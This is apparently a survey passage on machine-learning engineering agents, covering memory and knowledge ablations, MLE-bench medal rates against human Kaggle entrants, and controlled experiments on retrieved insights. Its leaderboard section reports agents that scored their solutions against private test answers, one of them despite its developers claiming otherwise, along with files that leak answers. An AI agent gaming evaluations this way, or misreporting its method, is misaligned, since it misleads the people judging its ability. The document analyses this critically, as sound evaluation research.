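*Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the three tiers of memory in ML-Master 2.0 to the caches in a computer. The lowest tier holds the raw code and output of current work. When the agent finishes a phase, a language model condenses these into a summary for the middle tier, and the raw records are removed from the prompt. On one competition, this kept the longest prompt to about 70,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) instead of more than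 200,000. The top tier holds lessons from finished tasks, and a new task starts with the lessons from every earlier task whose description is similar enough. The agent's starting lessons came from 407 other competitions, and the time spent building them does not count toward its 24-hour limit per task.

The table converts the published medal rates of all three agents into numbers of competitions.

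| Agent | Part removed | Medals with it | Medals without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMLGen, before adding links between branches | Knowledge base | 11 | 9 |
| MLEvolve | Knowledge base and memory of the current run | 18 | 15 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Lessons from other competitions | 16 | 12 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Summaries of finished phases | 16 | 13 |

Every removal lowered the count, but a second run of the same agent can win a different number of medals. Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane (2026), in *Why Solve It Twice?*, cite a standard deviation of about 4.4 points for medal rates on this set, or roughly one competition. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 6.2 points. AutoMLGen's gain from its knowledge base is about 1.5 times that figure, which could easily be chance. MLEvolve's drop is 2.2 times the same figure, and ML-Master 2.0's drop without its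 lessons from other competitions is 2.9 times. This last result is the hardest to attribute to chance, even though Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once.

The ablations also show that other components can matter as much as memory, or more. MLEvolve lost the same three medals when Du and colleagues replaced its improved search with plain tree search. When Zhu and colleagues removed the lowest tier from ML-Master 2.0, the agent could no longer improve its code from feedback, and it won only 5 medals despite having all its lessons from other competitions. Losing the ability to try again lowers an agent's performance much more than losing those lessons.

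Agent K and AutoMind draw on earlier work in other ways. AutoMind's base of forum posts and research papers stays fixed while the agent works, according to Stocker, and the agent consults it while searching a tree of solutions. Agent K follows a psychological theory of how people learn from experience: it acts, observes the result, and reflects on it to form more general guidance. Kim and colleagues describe Agent K's memory as a summary of past competitions that all tasks share, while Stocker describes chains of reasoning that the agent's scaffold produces, with no outside store to search.

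Agent K's developers compared it with a simpler agent that retrieved text from a database covering 24 Kaggle competitions, none of them in the test set, and Agent K did better. The two agents differ in more than their memory, so the result cannot show how much Agent K's memory helped. It does suggest that access to Kaggle material is not enough to make a simple agent competitive.

### HASTE and the choice of what to load

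Kim and colleagues tested the selection of lessons directly. Their agent, HASTE, writes two to five lessons after each competition. Another language model then labels each lesson as applying only to that competition, to all competitions with the same kind of data, or to machine learning in general. The store holds 159 skills: 5 general ones, 46 for a kind of data (text, tables or images), and 108 for single competitions. One general skill is a warning that combining a strong model with a weaker one can make predictions worse. HASTE learned this while classifying pictures of dogs and cats, and later avoided the mistake in two other image competitions.

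The ablation compared three ways of loading skills from the same store on eight competitions. One version loaded only the 10 to 60 skills that matched the task, another loaded all 159 (about 145,000 characters of text), and the third loaded none. The language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), the rest of the scaffold and the number of rounds stayed the same.

| Skills loaded | Medals in 8 competitions | Mean test score | Output tokens |
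|---|---|---|---|
| Matching skills | 8 | 0.949 | 2.27 million |
| All skills | 5 | 0.910 | 3.78 million |
| No skills | 5 | 0.893 | 1.86 million |

Loading all the skills doubled the agent's output but won it no more medals than loading none. In one text competition, the agent with all the skills kept trying a large model that ran out of memory, apparently because a skill recommended it. The agent without skills chose simpler models and scored higher. DS-Agent also performed worse when its prompt held more than one script.

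The evidence for the difference is weak. The versions with matching skills and with all skills produced 16 results between them, and the three that missed a medal all came from the version with all skills. If the misses were distributed at random, this would happen in 56 of 560 arrangements, or 10% of the time. Kim and colleagues report this figure and call their tests underpowered.

Leakage is also a problem, because the matching skills include those from earlier attempts at the same competition. Kim and colleagues say that these give the agent a "known-good starting point", which someone with a new problem would not have. Two of the largest gains were in predicting which requests for pizza would succeed and in identifying birds by sound. The store has no separate set of skills for audio, so the gain on birds probably came largely from earlier attempts at that competition. The version with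 all skills had the same lessons in its prompt, so its result still shows that an agent can fail to benefit from useful advice when it is mixed in with many other skills. The comparison with no skills is a poorer guide to how HASTE would do on a new problem.

HASTE's larger test avoids loading skills from the same competition but has a different flaw. In a first pass over the 22 competitions, the agent won 9 medals. Kim and colleagues then reran only the 13 failures, with general skills and those for the same kind of data, and the agent won 8 more. They count 17 medals in total and attribute the increase to the skills. But the total could not fall, because the agent kept its medals and retried only its failures. If each failure had a 20% chance of winning a medal on a retry without skills, two or three would be expected to win one. Rerunning all 22 competitions both with and without skills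 would have separated the effect of the skills from the effect of retrying.

The reruns also reached their best score sooner, after an average of 7.8 rounds instead of 16.3. The agent judged its proposed changes by validation score, and it kept 85% of them once it had at least 50 skills, compared with 42% when it had 15 or fewer.

### Stocker's test with retrieval on and off

Stocker added a case bank to R&D-Agent, an open-source agent from Microsoft, with a setting that turns off retrieval without changing the rest of the agent. In each loop, R&D-Agent forms a hypothesis about what would improve the score, writes code, runs it, judges the result and decides whether to keep it. With retrieval on, Stocker's version uses the hypothesis to search for similar cases, puts their summaries beside the hypothesis, and gives their full code to the part of the agent that writes the new script.

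Stocker has five rules for storing a solution, which he calls "quality gates". The first four check that the code ran, gave a readable score, beat the best result so far and was not a near-duplicate (a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more to a stored case that scores at least as well). At the fifth, a language model labels the case with its type of model and main techniques but never rejects it.

The agent keeps a separate record of solutions that crashed or gave no readable score, and uses it as a later warning. It discards solutions that ran properly but did not improve the score. The bank therefore has nothing like the Kaggle competitor's list of things that did not help, and the agent may retry a harmless but useless idea in a later run.

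Stocker used Gemma 4 31B, a language model that Google released in April 2026 and that is small enough to run on a company's own computers. He aims to build an agent that small engineering teams can run without sending data elsewhere, but in these tests he used Google's hosted version of the model.

Stocker tested the agent on two Kaggle competitions, NOMAD 2018, which concerns transparent conducting oxides, and Spaceship Titanic, which asks for a yes-or-no prediction from tabular data. The case bank started with 60 successful cases, 30 from each of these competitions. For each competition, he ran the agent four times with retrieval and four times without, with eight loops per run. One run without retrieval crashed in its last loop. The table gives the best validation score of every run.

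| Run | Spaceship Titanic accuracy, without cases | Spaceship Titanic accuracy, with cases | NOMAD error, without cases | NOMAD error, with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8090 | 0.8161 | 0.0658 | 0.0671 |
| 2 | 0.8133 | 0.8143 | 0.0568 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.8128 | 0.8170 | 0.0609 | 0.0612 |
| 4 | 0.8042 | 0.8115 | 0.0596 | 0.0621 |
| Mean | 0.8098 | 0.8147 | 0.0608 | 0.0632 |

On Spaceship Titanic, cases raised mean accuracy by half a percentage point. When each of the four runs with cases is compared with each of the four without, the run with cases scored higher in 14 of the 16 pairs. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance 11% of the time. On NOMAD, the runs without cases did better, with a lower error in 13 of the 16 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 20% of the time. With only four runs on each side, the split would have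 had to be 16 to 0 to meet the usual 5% threshold. Stocker presents the results as exploratory, and they are consistent with a small benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

Even the gain on Spaceship Titanic is less than half the size of a known error in the scores. When Stocker submitted the solutions from one run to Kaggle, the public scores were about 0.012 lower than the agent's validation scores. The comparison is still fair if both versions overfit equally, but an agent that retrieves solutions because they had high validation scores could overfit more.

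The cases gave the agent no clear head start in the first loop, even though the bank already held 30 successful solutions to the same competition. On Spaceship Titanic, the runs with cases began at 0.8031 on average, and three of the four runs without cases began higher than that. On NOMAD, the runs with cases had a slightly worse average start. Stocker suggests that the retrieved cases may have kept the agent close to solutions of a certain quality when it should have searched more widely, but he notes that he did not test this explanation. Alternatively, Gemma may already have known enough about these well-known kinds of problem to match the stored solutions.

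Stocker also tried to detect whether the agent had used the cases it retrieved. His program compared the new script with each retrieved one by their overlap in short sequences of code, and counted a case as reused if both this overlap and the cosine similarity were high enough. All 108 retrievals in the log passed, but the log may leave out the failures. Each run made 27 to 31 retrieval attempts, of which 11 to 15 met both thresholds, so eight runs would give roughly 108 passes. Stocker acknowledges that two scripts for the same competition will share some code even if neither influenced the other. The developers of MARS report a similar statistic, that 63% of the lessons it applied came from a different branch of its search. This measures how often the agent used lessons, not whether they improved its models.

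The outside checks do not show that the case bank helps either. One run on NOMAD, with retrieval off, earned a silver medal under MLE-bench's rules in seven of its eight loops, a good result for a small model.

Stocker designed the bank to carry knowledge from one competition to another, but he has not yet tested whether it does. He argues that a fair test needs many good cases from many kinds of competition. He plans to build such a bank by running the agent across MLE-bench, and then to give the agent a competition that the bank does not cover. In his existing test, he found no clear benefit from retrieval, even under the unusually favourable condition that the cases came from the same competitions the agent was working on.

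### What a removal test changes

Removing a whole knowledge source takes away specific facts about similar problems, general advice, and a block of text that may steer the agent towards a more careful approach. ML-Master 2.0's four lost medals could come from any of these losses. One could find out by giving the agent the same quantity of lessons from unrelated competitions. Guo and colleagues came closest to this test with their random scripts. Kim and colleagues varied which lessons the agent saw, but this changed the amount of text as well as its relevance, since their full store was about six times as long as the matching skills.

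The developers also chose what went into each source. Guo and colleagues picked Kaggle competitions with the same three kinds of data as their test tasks, and the AutoMLGen team selected its entries by hand. Someone who knows a benchmark well will tend to collect advice that suits it, even without copying any answers, and an ordinary user's collection may be less well suited to their tasks. Zhu and colleagues excluded the benchmark's own competitions, which prevents the most direct leakage, but some of the other 407 may still closely resemble them.

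A knowledge source also helps less when the model has already learned its contents. AutoMLGen, with its knowledge base and a 2025 DeepSeek model, won 15 medals in the 22 competitions. MLEvolve also won 15 with its knowledge base and memory removed, using a newer Gemini model, a better graphics processor and an improved search.

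## Benchmark scores against human Kaggle competitors

Unlike developers' ablations, which compare versions of an agent, MLE-bench also compares agents with people. Chan and colleagues chose its 75 competitions by starting from 5,673 finished ones, dropping those that Kaggle had not vetted closely, and reviewing the remaining 586 by hand. The 75 include 22 of low complexity, which make up MLE-bench Lite, 38 of medium complexity, and 15 of high complexity. They estimate that an experienced engineer would need more than ten hours for a high-complexity task, not counting the time to train models.

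### How an agent earns a medal

Kaggle often keeps the private test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the published training data, usually 10% of it. They compare an agent's score on the new set with the original private leaderboard, so agents and people are scored on different test data. They checked that sample submissions scored about the same on both sets.

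In the standard setup, an agent has 24 hours per competition on a machine with one graphics processor. The agent can check whether its submission file is valid, but the check doesn't show a score. The rules forbid the agent from writing predictions by hand or looking up solutions online. Because results vary between runs, the benchmark's maintainers ask developers to run every competition at least three times.

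The rank needed for a medal depends on how many teams entered:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, bronze goes down to 150th place (10%), silver to 75th, and gold to 13th (10 + 0.002 × 1,500). An agent whose score would have put it in 140th place gets a bronze medal. In a competition with 600 teams, 140th place earns no medal, because bronze stops at 100th. In one with 200 teams, bronze goes down to 80th place, so a team can win a medal even if more than a third of the teams beat it.

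Three runs of 75 competitions make 225 attempts, so each medal adds 0.44 percentage points to the medal rate. A rate of 100% would be a rare record for a person. When Chan and colleagues checked in 2024, only nine people had won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions. The comparison favors people in one way, because they often had weeks or months for a competition, and agents in another, because they can use methods invented after the older competitions took place.

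### From 17% to 76% in two years

In October 2024, AIDE running OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest medal rate in Chan and colleagues' tests, at 16.9%. By February 2026, MLEvolve had reached 61.3% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Later results come from papers by the agents' developers. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports 70.2%, and *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48.

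| Date | Agent | Language model | Hours per task | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 16.9% |
| June 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.3% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 70.2% |
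| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 | 76.0% |

AIBuildAI-2 also reached 70.7% in 24 hours, using Claude Opus 4.7. The table omits two February 2026 entries marked on the leaderboard for known leakage: Disarray, which combined four language models and reached 77.8%, and LoongFlow, which reached 62.7%.

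Agents improved on tasks of every complexity. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in about 36% of attempts at low-complexity competitions and 12% at high-complexity ones. MLEvolve won medals in 80% and 42%, respectively.

Small differences between the top scores mean little. Pro² Agent won 53 medals in 24 hours and 57 in 48, but had only one run at each time limit. MLEvolve's three runs gave a standard error of 1.33 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points for a single run. If Pro² Agent varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The four extra medals are a gain of 5.3 points, or 1.6 standard deviations, so they could be due to chance.

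### Models, search, knowledge and time

Most entries differ from earlier ones in several ways at once. Compared with ML-Master, for example, ML-Master 2.0 had a newer model, a new memory, different graphics processors and twice as much time. Some pairs of entries allow a fairer comparison.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | AIDE, 24 hours | 8.7% | 16.9% |
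| o1-preview to GPT-5, and 24 hours to 12 | R&D-Agent | 22.4% | 35.1% |
| AIDE to R&D-Agent | o1-preview, 24 hours | 16.9% | 22.4% |
| ML-Master to InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1, 12 hours | 29.3% | 36.4% |
| 12 hours to 24 | PiEvolve, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 52.0% | 61.3% |

A better model nearly doubled AIDE's medal rate. R&D-Agent's rate also rose by more than half with a better model and half the running time, although its developers may have changed the scaffold between the two entries. Changing the scaffold added 5 to 7 points. An extra 12 hours added 9 points for PiEvolve, but running AIDE with GPT-4o for 100 hours instead of 24 raised its medal rate only from 8.7% to 11.8%.

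A scaffold can also save time. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) describes Iris, an agent that reached 64.9% in 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. AIBuildAI needed 24 hours to reach 63.1% with the same model. Iris won gold in 39.1% of attempts, compared with 25.8% for AIBuildAI.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran a more controlled test, giving every agent the same hardware, the same language models and 24 hours on 30 of the competitions. Their own agent, Malena, is a single long session in which the model can read and write files and run commands. Its scaffold adds little more than tools for submitting solutions, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for the best of four published scaffolds, which included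 MLEvolve and ScienceFlow.

None of the 17 pairings of a published scaffold with a model beat Malena by a statistically significant margin. MLEvolve did better than Malena on average with Gemma 4 31B, the small model that Stocker used, but this difference could be due to chance. Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their own agent more carefully than the others.

They also added parts one at a time. The largest gain came from letting the model work directly with files and commands instead of returning a whole script in a single reply. With that in place, it made no significant difference which of four ways of searching through solutions they used. Running three agents in parallel and letting them send each other messages lowered the medal rate from 55.7% to 33.3% on a harder set of 14 competitions.

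This suggests that elaborate search methods made up for weaknesses that newer models don't have. Small models may still need extra scaffolding. In *MLExpert* (2026), one small model won medals in 47.0% of attempts on the low-complexity set with a scaffold built for machine-learning engineering, and in 36.4% with the general-purpose Claude Code.

Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the scaffold matters more, at least early in a run. Pro² Agent first lists the problems likely to limit its score, such as too little memory or misleading labels, then looks for remedies and tests them one at a time. On the 22 low-complexity competitions, Chen and colleagues compared it with two simpler agents that used the same models.

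| Agent | Medal rate of first solution | Medal rate after five solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and improves code directly | 12.1% | 30.3% |
| Searches the web for methods first | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| Pro² Agent | 57.6% | 66.7% |

Searching the web more than doubled the medal rate of the first solution. After five solutions, the advantage shrank to 6 points, about one standard error, so retrieved knowledge may mostly have saved the agent some early attempts. Pro² Agent kept its lead, but Chen and colleagues compared the first few solutions, while Brilliantov and colleagues compared results after a full day. A simple agent with a strong model may catch up by then. Web searches can also cause leakage by finding the winners' reports.

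### Leaked answers and crowded leaderboards

Some of the tasks include files that reveal the answers. In a competition on finding structures in kidney images, the files given to the agent include the outlines it is supposed to draw. In one on locating smartphones, they include the log of a precise reference receiver, from which an agent can work out the true positions. The test files for a gesture-recognition task still contain the labels. In a competition on predicting which requests for free pizza will succeed, one data field can name the person who gave the pizza, so an agent that notices the field can make perfect predictions.

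If an agent used all four leaks to win medals it would otherwise have missed, its medal rate would rise by 5.3 points. The pizza leak may also explain some of the large gain that Kim and colleagues found with HASTE on that competition, though better modelling may explain it instead.

Other faults make a task harder. In one chemistry competition, entrants predict the strength of interactions between atoms, but the benchmark leaves out the test molecules' three-dimensional structures, which the Kaggle competitors had. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired this task and three of the leaks before comparing published scaffolds.

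Three competitions have such crowded leaderboards that the top score is barely better than the median, according to the maintainers. *MLE-World* (2026) describes another, a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, in which 150 teams have a perfect score of 1.0. A submission scoring 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the field but wins no medal, although its gap from a perfect score has no practical importance.

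For this reason, *MLE-World* ranks agents mainly by percentile, the share of human teams they beat. Ranking by percentile can give a different order from ranking by medals. Over 51 attempts, AIDE won six gold medals and an alternative called Fusion won three. But Fusion's average rank was 10 percentile points higher, and it produced a valid submission 96% of the time, compared with 78% for AIDE.

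### Agents that use test scores

The leaderboard flags some entries for leakage, which is a more serious problem than faulty files. In February 2026, hundredwz submitted LoongFlow's scores to the leaderboard (*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, 2026). LoongFlow keeps a collection of solutions and develops the most promising ones further. Another developer pointed out that LoongFlow judged these solutions by their scores on the private test answers, and wanted a separate leaderboard for agents that did this. A maintainer replied that entrants did not have to publish their code or full methods, and accepted the entry. The maintainers later moved LoongFlow and Disarray to a separate table.

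The move did not settle the dispute. A participant who examined the published material behind the other entries reported that two more agents used test results. Famou-Agent's public code graded each solution against the test answers and added a bonus for a medal, though its developers had said that the agent used only its own validation data. Kapso stopped working on a competition once it won a medal, as its developers disclosed. This prevents an agent from replacing a winning solution with one that scores better on validation data but worse on the test. Both agents stayed on the main leaderboard. Only 15 of its 28 entries came with complete code, so developers who disclosed less ran a smaller risk of losing their place.

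Brilliantov and colleagues' results give some idea of how much using test scores helps. On their 14 harder competitions, Malena's medal rate was 55.7% when it chose its final submission by validation score, and would have been 60.4% if it had chosen by test score. For the three agents that sent each other messages, the same change would have raised the rate from 33.3% to 53.0%. LoongFlow used test scores throughout its search, which could help more than using them once at the end.

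It is harder to tell whether an agent has reused a winner's ideas. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted scores for Cobra Agent, built by the company Dalpha. Cobra won medals in AI4Code, a competition to put the cells of a computer notebook in the right order, with scores of 0.855 to 0.861. The bronze threshold was 0.853. Other agents had made 190 attempts without winning a medal, and their best score was 0.836.

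Another participant read Dalpha's released code and found six design choices that also appear in the winning solution from 2022, including how the model reads the notebook and how it represents each cell's position. Dalpha had said that the agent did not search the web, and the participant noted that a language model could have learned the winning design from public Kaggle material during training. In that case, Cobra broke no rule, but its medals are weak evidence of how it would do on a problem with no public solution.

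The maintainers paused new submissions on April 24, 2026. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) cites fairness concerns as one reason. Dalpha's entry remained open while the company waited for new criteria.

Without a working leaderboard, readers have to check new results themselves. In May, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) reported 20 medals in the 22 low-complexity competitions from a single run. But its list omits one of the official 22, the New York taxi competition, and includes a gold medal in Spaceship Titanic, which is not on the official list. The agent won no medal in the taxi competition, which warlockee blamed on an error in the grader. On the official list, the agent won medals in 19 of the 22 competitions, or 86%. *Praxist* (2026) avoids comparisons with the public leaderboard because the leaderboard's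 entries come from runs under different conditions.

The maintainers of MLE-bench postponed correcting its known faults so that existing scores would stay comparable, and they have promised to correct them in a second version. Brilliantov and colleagues still found the faults in the official files in October 2026, and Chen and colleagues' results from November are for the original 75 competitions.

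### What models may remember

Chan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o did better on competitions it had seen in training. They measured its familiarity with each competition by the average probability it gave to every token in the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are often written by winners. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. They then rewrote all 75 task descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. The medal rate was 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the new ones. A program that compares code also found no plagiarism in the medal-winning solutions.

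These tests apply only to GPT-4o, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A model that wins so few medals may lack the skill to carry out a strategy it remembers, so a stronger model could benefit more from the same training data. Newer models have also had more chances to learn test material. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that 96% of the test problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had leaked into the recent model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. When given a few test examples, some models write out others with their answers. This evidence comes from other benchmarks, but Kaggle's winning solutions are just as public.

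### Medals and research ability

A medal shows that, given a defined problem, an agent can build a model that predicts better than most human entrants' models did. To do this, the agent has to prepare data, manage long training runs and find out why a model performs badly, as AI researchers also do. Chan and colleagues point out that Kaggle's organisers have already stated the problem, cleaned the data and chosen the measure of success, whereas a researcher may have to start without any of these.

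Early agents did poorly on research problems. *MLRC-Bench* consists of seven competitions that call for new research methods. Its best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model from late 2024, closed only 9.3% of the gap between a baseline solution and the top human entry. Ideas that a language model rated as innovative did not reliably work better. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 9.3% figure is a poor guide to their current ability.

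Brilliantov and colleagues made a more recent comparison on NatureBench, a set of scientific tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals, where an agent succeeds if it beats the best published result. On 40 of these tasks, Malena succeeded in 21.7% of attempts with GLM 5.2 and 26.7% with the stronger Kimi K3, even though the researchers scored each run by the submission that did best on the test set. The same agent with GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% of its Kaggle attempts. Less familiar problems could explain part of the difference, but beating every published method is also harder than finishing in the top 10% or even the top 40% of a competition.

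PostTrainBench is closer to the work of AI companies. The agent receives a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and has to train it to do well on a particular test. Four base models and seven tests give 28 combinations. The agent has to find training data and choose a method as well as write the code. Chen and colleagues list these average scores, in which the official models are the versions that the base models' own developers trained to follow instructions:

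| Who trained the model | Average | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Using software functions (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official models | 51.1 | 29.2 | 85.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 41.8 | 13.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 | 7.5 | 94.4 |
| Pro² Agent | 30.7 | 5.8 | 78.6 |

The published agents had 10 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and Pro² Agent had 24 hours on the slower A100. GPT-5.6 beat the official models at using software functions, but every agent fell far behind them in competition mathematics. Pro² Agent matches the best 24-hour medal rate on MLE-bench but scores 20 points below the official models on these seven tests. The agents had an easier goal in one respect, because they could train a separate model for each test, while each official model has to do well on all seven.

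## Controlled experiments on what past experience adds

Leaderboard entries differ in too many ways to show how much an agent gains from earlier work. In October and November 2026, three research groups published experiments that keep the agent fixed and vary only what it knows or remembers. One group gave an agent lessons from other people's solutions, another let agents carry their own work from task to task, and the third changed what an agent remembered within a single task.

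### How retrieved knowledge leaks answers

An agent that reads about earlier competitions may read about the one it is working on. Some systems, including ML-Master 2.0, therefore exclude the benchmark's competitions by name.

In *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, Jin, Li and colleagues explain why excluding only the tested contest by name is not enough. Kaggle held two rounds of the AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize. The organisers wrote that the second round built on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first round's winning solution. An agent tested on the first round can therefore still get that code from the second.

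A memory that grows during a benchmark can leak information in the same way. If an agent attempts the second round first and stores what it learns, it starts the first round with knowledge that nobody had when that round took place.

Jin and colleagues built a benchmark, MLE-InsightBench, to close these routes. They grouped 160 Kaggle competitions launched since 2020 into 12 domains, mostly by clustering embeddings of their descriptions. They test the agent on one target competition from each domain and use the other 148 as sources of knowledge. No source may be a later edition of a target or reuse a target's solution. Earlier editions are allowed because an engineer facing a new competition could read about them. The agent has no web search, and a blocklist of 1,985 address patterns keeps the program that studies the sources from opening pages about the targets.

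Some leakage may remain. Some sources are more recent than the target in their domain, and their winners may have learned a trick from the target's winning report without reusing any code. The targets' solutions may also have been in the language models' training data. Jin and colleagues point out that this affects the agent equally with and without the extra knowledge. That is true of DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that runs the agent, but not of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which wrote up the knowledge. Anything GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had memorized about the targets could help only the runs that used its text. Such help is less likely because the model had to cite the source passages behind each piece of advice.

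### Lessons from 148 competitions

The program that studies the sources, MLE-InsightForge, reads their descriptions, data, gold-medal notebooks and winners' reports. It writes three kinds of text, which Jin and colleagues call insights:

- A competition insight explains the decisions behind one competition's winning solutions. There are 148.
- A domain insight combines these into advice for a whole domain. There are 12.
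- An improvement insight pairs a problem that competitors ran into with the fix that worked. The program found 1,068 of these and condensed them into 16.

Each piece of advice consists of a condition the agent can check, an action and a reason. One example, from a competition on forecasting the number of small businesses in US counties, is to repeat the last known value if a county has very few businesses or its count has barely changed. An agent with a different kind of data can skip this advice.

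For each target, the agent receives the insight for that target's domain, the competition insights from the same domain and all 16 improvement insights. In "playbook" mode, the prompt contains the full text of all of these from the start. In "skill" mode, the prompt contains the full domain insight but only the name and a short description of each of the others, which the agent can open.

Jin and colleagues ran each version of the agent six times on each of the 12 targets, with 12 hours per run. They converted private-test scores to a common scale where higher is better. The last column accounts for the differences that a dozen comparisons will produce by luck.

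| Insights given | Average score | Targets with a significant gain | Same, after correcting for 12 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | | |
| All, skill mode | 0.676 | 11 | 11 |
| All, playbook mode | 0.673 | 11 | 10 |
| Domain only | 0.595 | 9 | 2 |
| Competition only | 0.608 | 8 | 4 |
| Improvement only | 0.611 | 8 | 0 |

This is much stronger evidence than the developers' ablations provide. With six runs on each side, the runs with insights would separate completely from those without by chance in only 2 of 924 arrangements. Stocker had four runs on each side, which gives 2 in 70.

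### What "123.9% better" measures

Jin and colleagues describe the rise from 0.302 to 0.676 as an improvement of 123.9%. This percentage depends on where their scale starts:

normalized score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

Here "worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest scores on that target among 18 runs: six without insights, six in skill mode and six in playbook mode. A score of 0 therefore means only that a run did as badly as the worst of the 18.

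The effect is easiest to see on Image Matching 2025, where the agent's average accuracy rose from 21.1 without insights to 35.2 in skill mode, a gain of 67%, or 680.8% on the normalized scale. These percentages imply that the worst run scored about 19.0. The agent averaged about 2.1 points above that score without insights and about 16.2 points above it with them, nearly eight times as much.

The overall figure has the same problem. If the floor on every target had been lower by the full distance between the worst and best runs, the averages would have been 0.651 and 0.838, and the same runs would have shown an improvement of 29%. The difference between the original averages, 0.374, is easier to interpret. On average, the insights moved the agent 37% of the way from the worst run to the best. How much this matters depends on how far apart those two runs were.

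### General guidance did most of the work

In skill mode, the agent opened a skill in only 19 of its 72 runs. It read a competition insight in 14 and an improvement insight in five. Skill mode still scored as well as playbook mode, so most of the gain must have come from the domain insight and short skill descriptions already in the prompt, as Jin and colleagues conclude. The domain insight alone raised the score to 0.595, a gain 78% as large as skill mode's.

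The 16 improvement insights are the same for every domain, yet they produced 83% of the gain on their own, and the competition insights produced 82%. The three texts differ considerably but were almost equally useful, perhaps because they contain much of the same sound advice.

Another explanation is that any long, careful text makes the agent work harder. The model used about 20,000 reasoning tokens per task without insights and 67,000 to 78,000 with insights of any kind. Runs with insights also lasted 24% to 48% longer. Jin and colleagues did not test the agent with an equal amount of irrelevant advice, so how much of the gain came from extra effort is unknown.

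They repeated the test on two targets with a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Target and model | No insights | Skill mode | Playbook mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Matching, accuracy: DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.1 | 35.2 | 33.8 |
| Image Matching, accuracy: GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.8 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| YouTube likes, error (lower is better): DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.0255 | 0.0249 | 0.0273 |
| YouTube likes, error (lower is better): GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0261 | 0.0251 | 0.0253 |

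On Image Matching, GPT-6.1 Sol did better without insights than DeepSeek V4 Flash did with them. Insights raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average above 43.34, the gold-medal threshold. GPT-6.1 Sol also opened skills in all 12 of its skill-mode runs, so stronger models may make more use of a library.

Image Matching is a favourable case because the sources included the previous year's edition of the same competition. But the insights also helped on targets with no closely related source competition, including an energy-forecasting task whose sources were all unrelated to energy.

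DeepSeek V4 Flash improved significantly on every target except predicting the likes on YouTube videos. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain on that target, reported as 38.2% in skill mode, was a 4% drop in error that could be due to chance. Neither model came close to the median human entrant's error of 0.0168.

### Agents that carry their own work forward

Few users will have a library compiled from 148 competitions, but an agent can also build up experience by continuing to work. Qin, Deng and colleagues tested this in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) with five agents, each running in its usual scaffold. One version of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from task to task, while the other started every task afresh.

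The tasks came in nine ordered series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. In one series, all five problems use the same table of 150 columns, and every answer depends on three columns from the same pool of eight, so finding useful columns in one problem helps with the next. In an equation-finding series, the fourth problem breaks a symmetry found in earlier ones, so agents that apply the old lesson without checking it go wrong. The datasets had neutral names so the models would not recognise them, and the agents never saw their private-test scores.

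Qin and colleagues converted the scores to rewards from 0 to 100 and measured how efficiently each agent used its time:

U = (1/B) × ∫₀ᴮ r(t) dt

Here B is the time limit and r(t) is the reward of the best solution submitted by time t, or zero before the first valid submission. U is therefore the average of r(t) over the 30 minutes, and an agent can raise it by finding better solutions or by finding them sooner.

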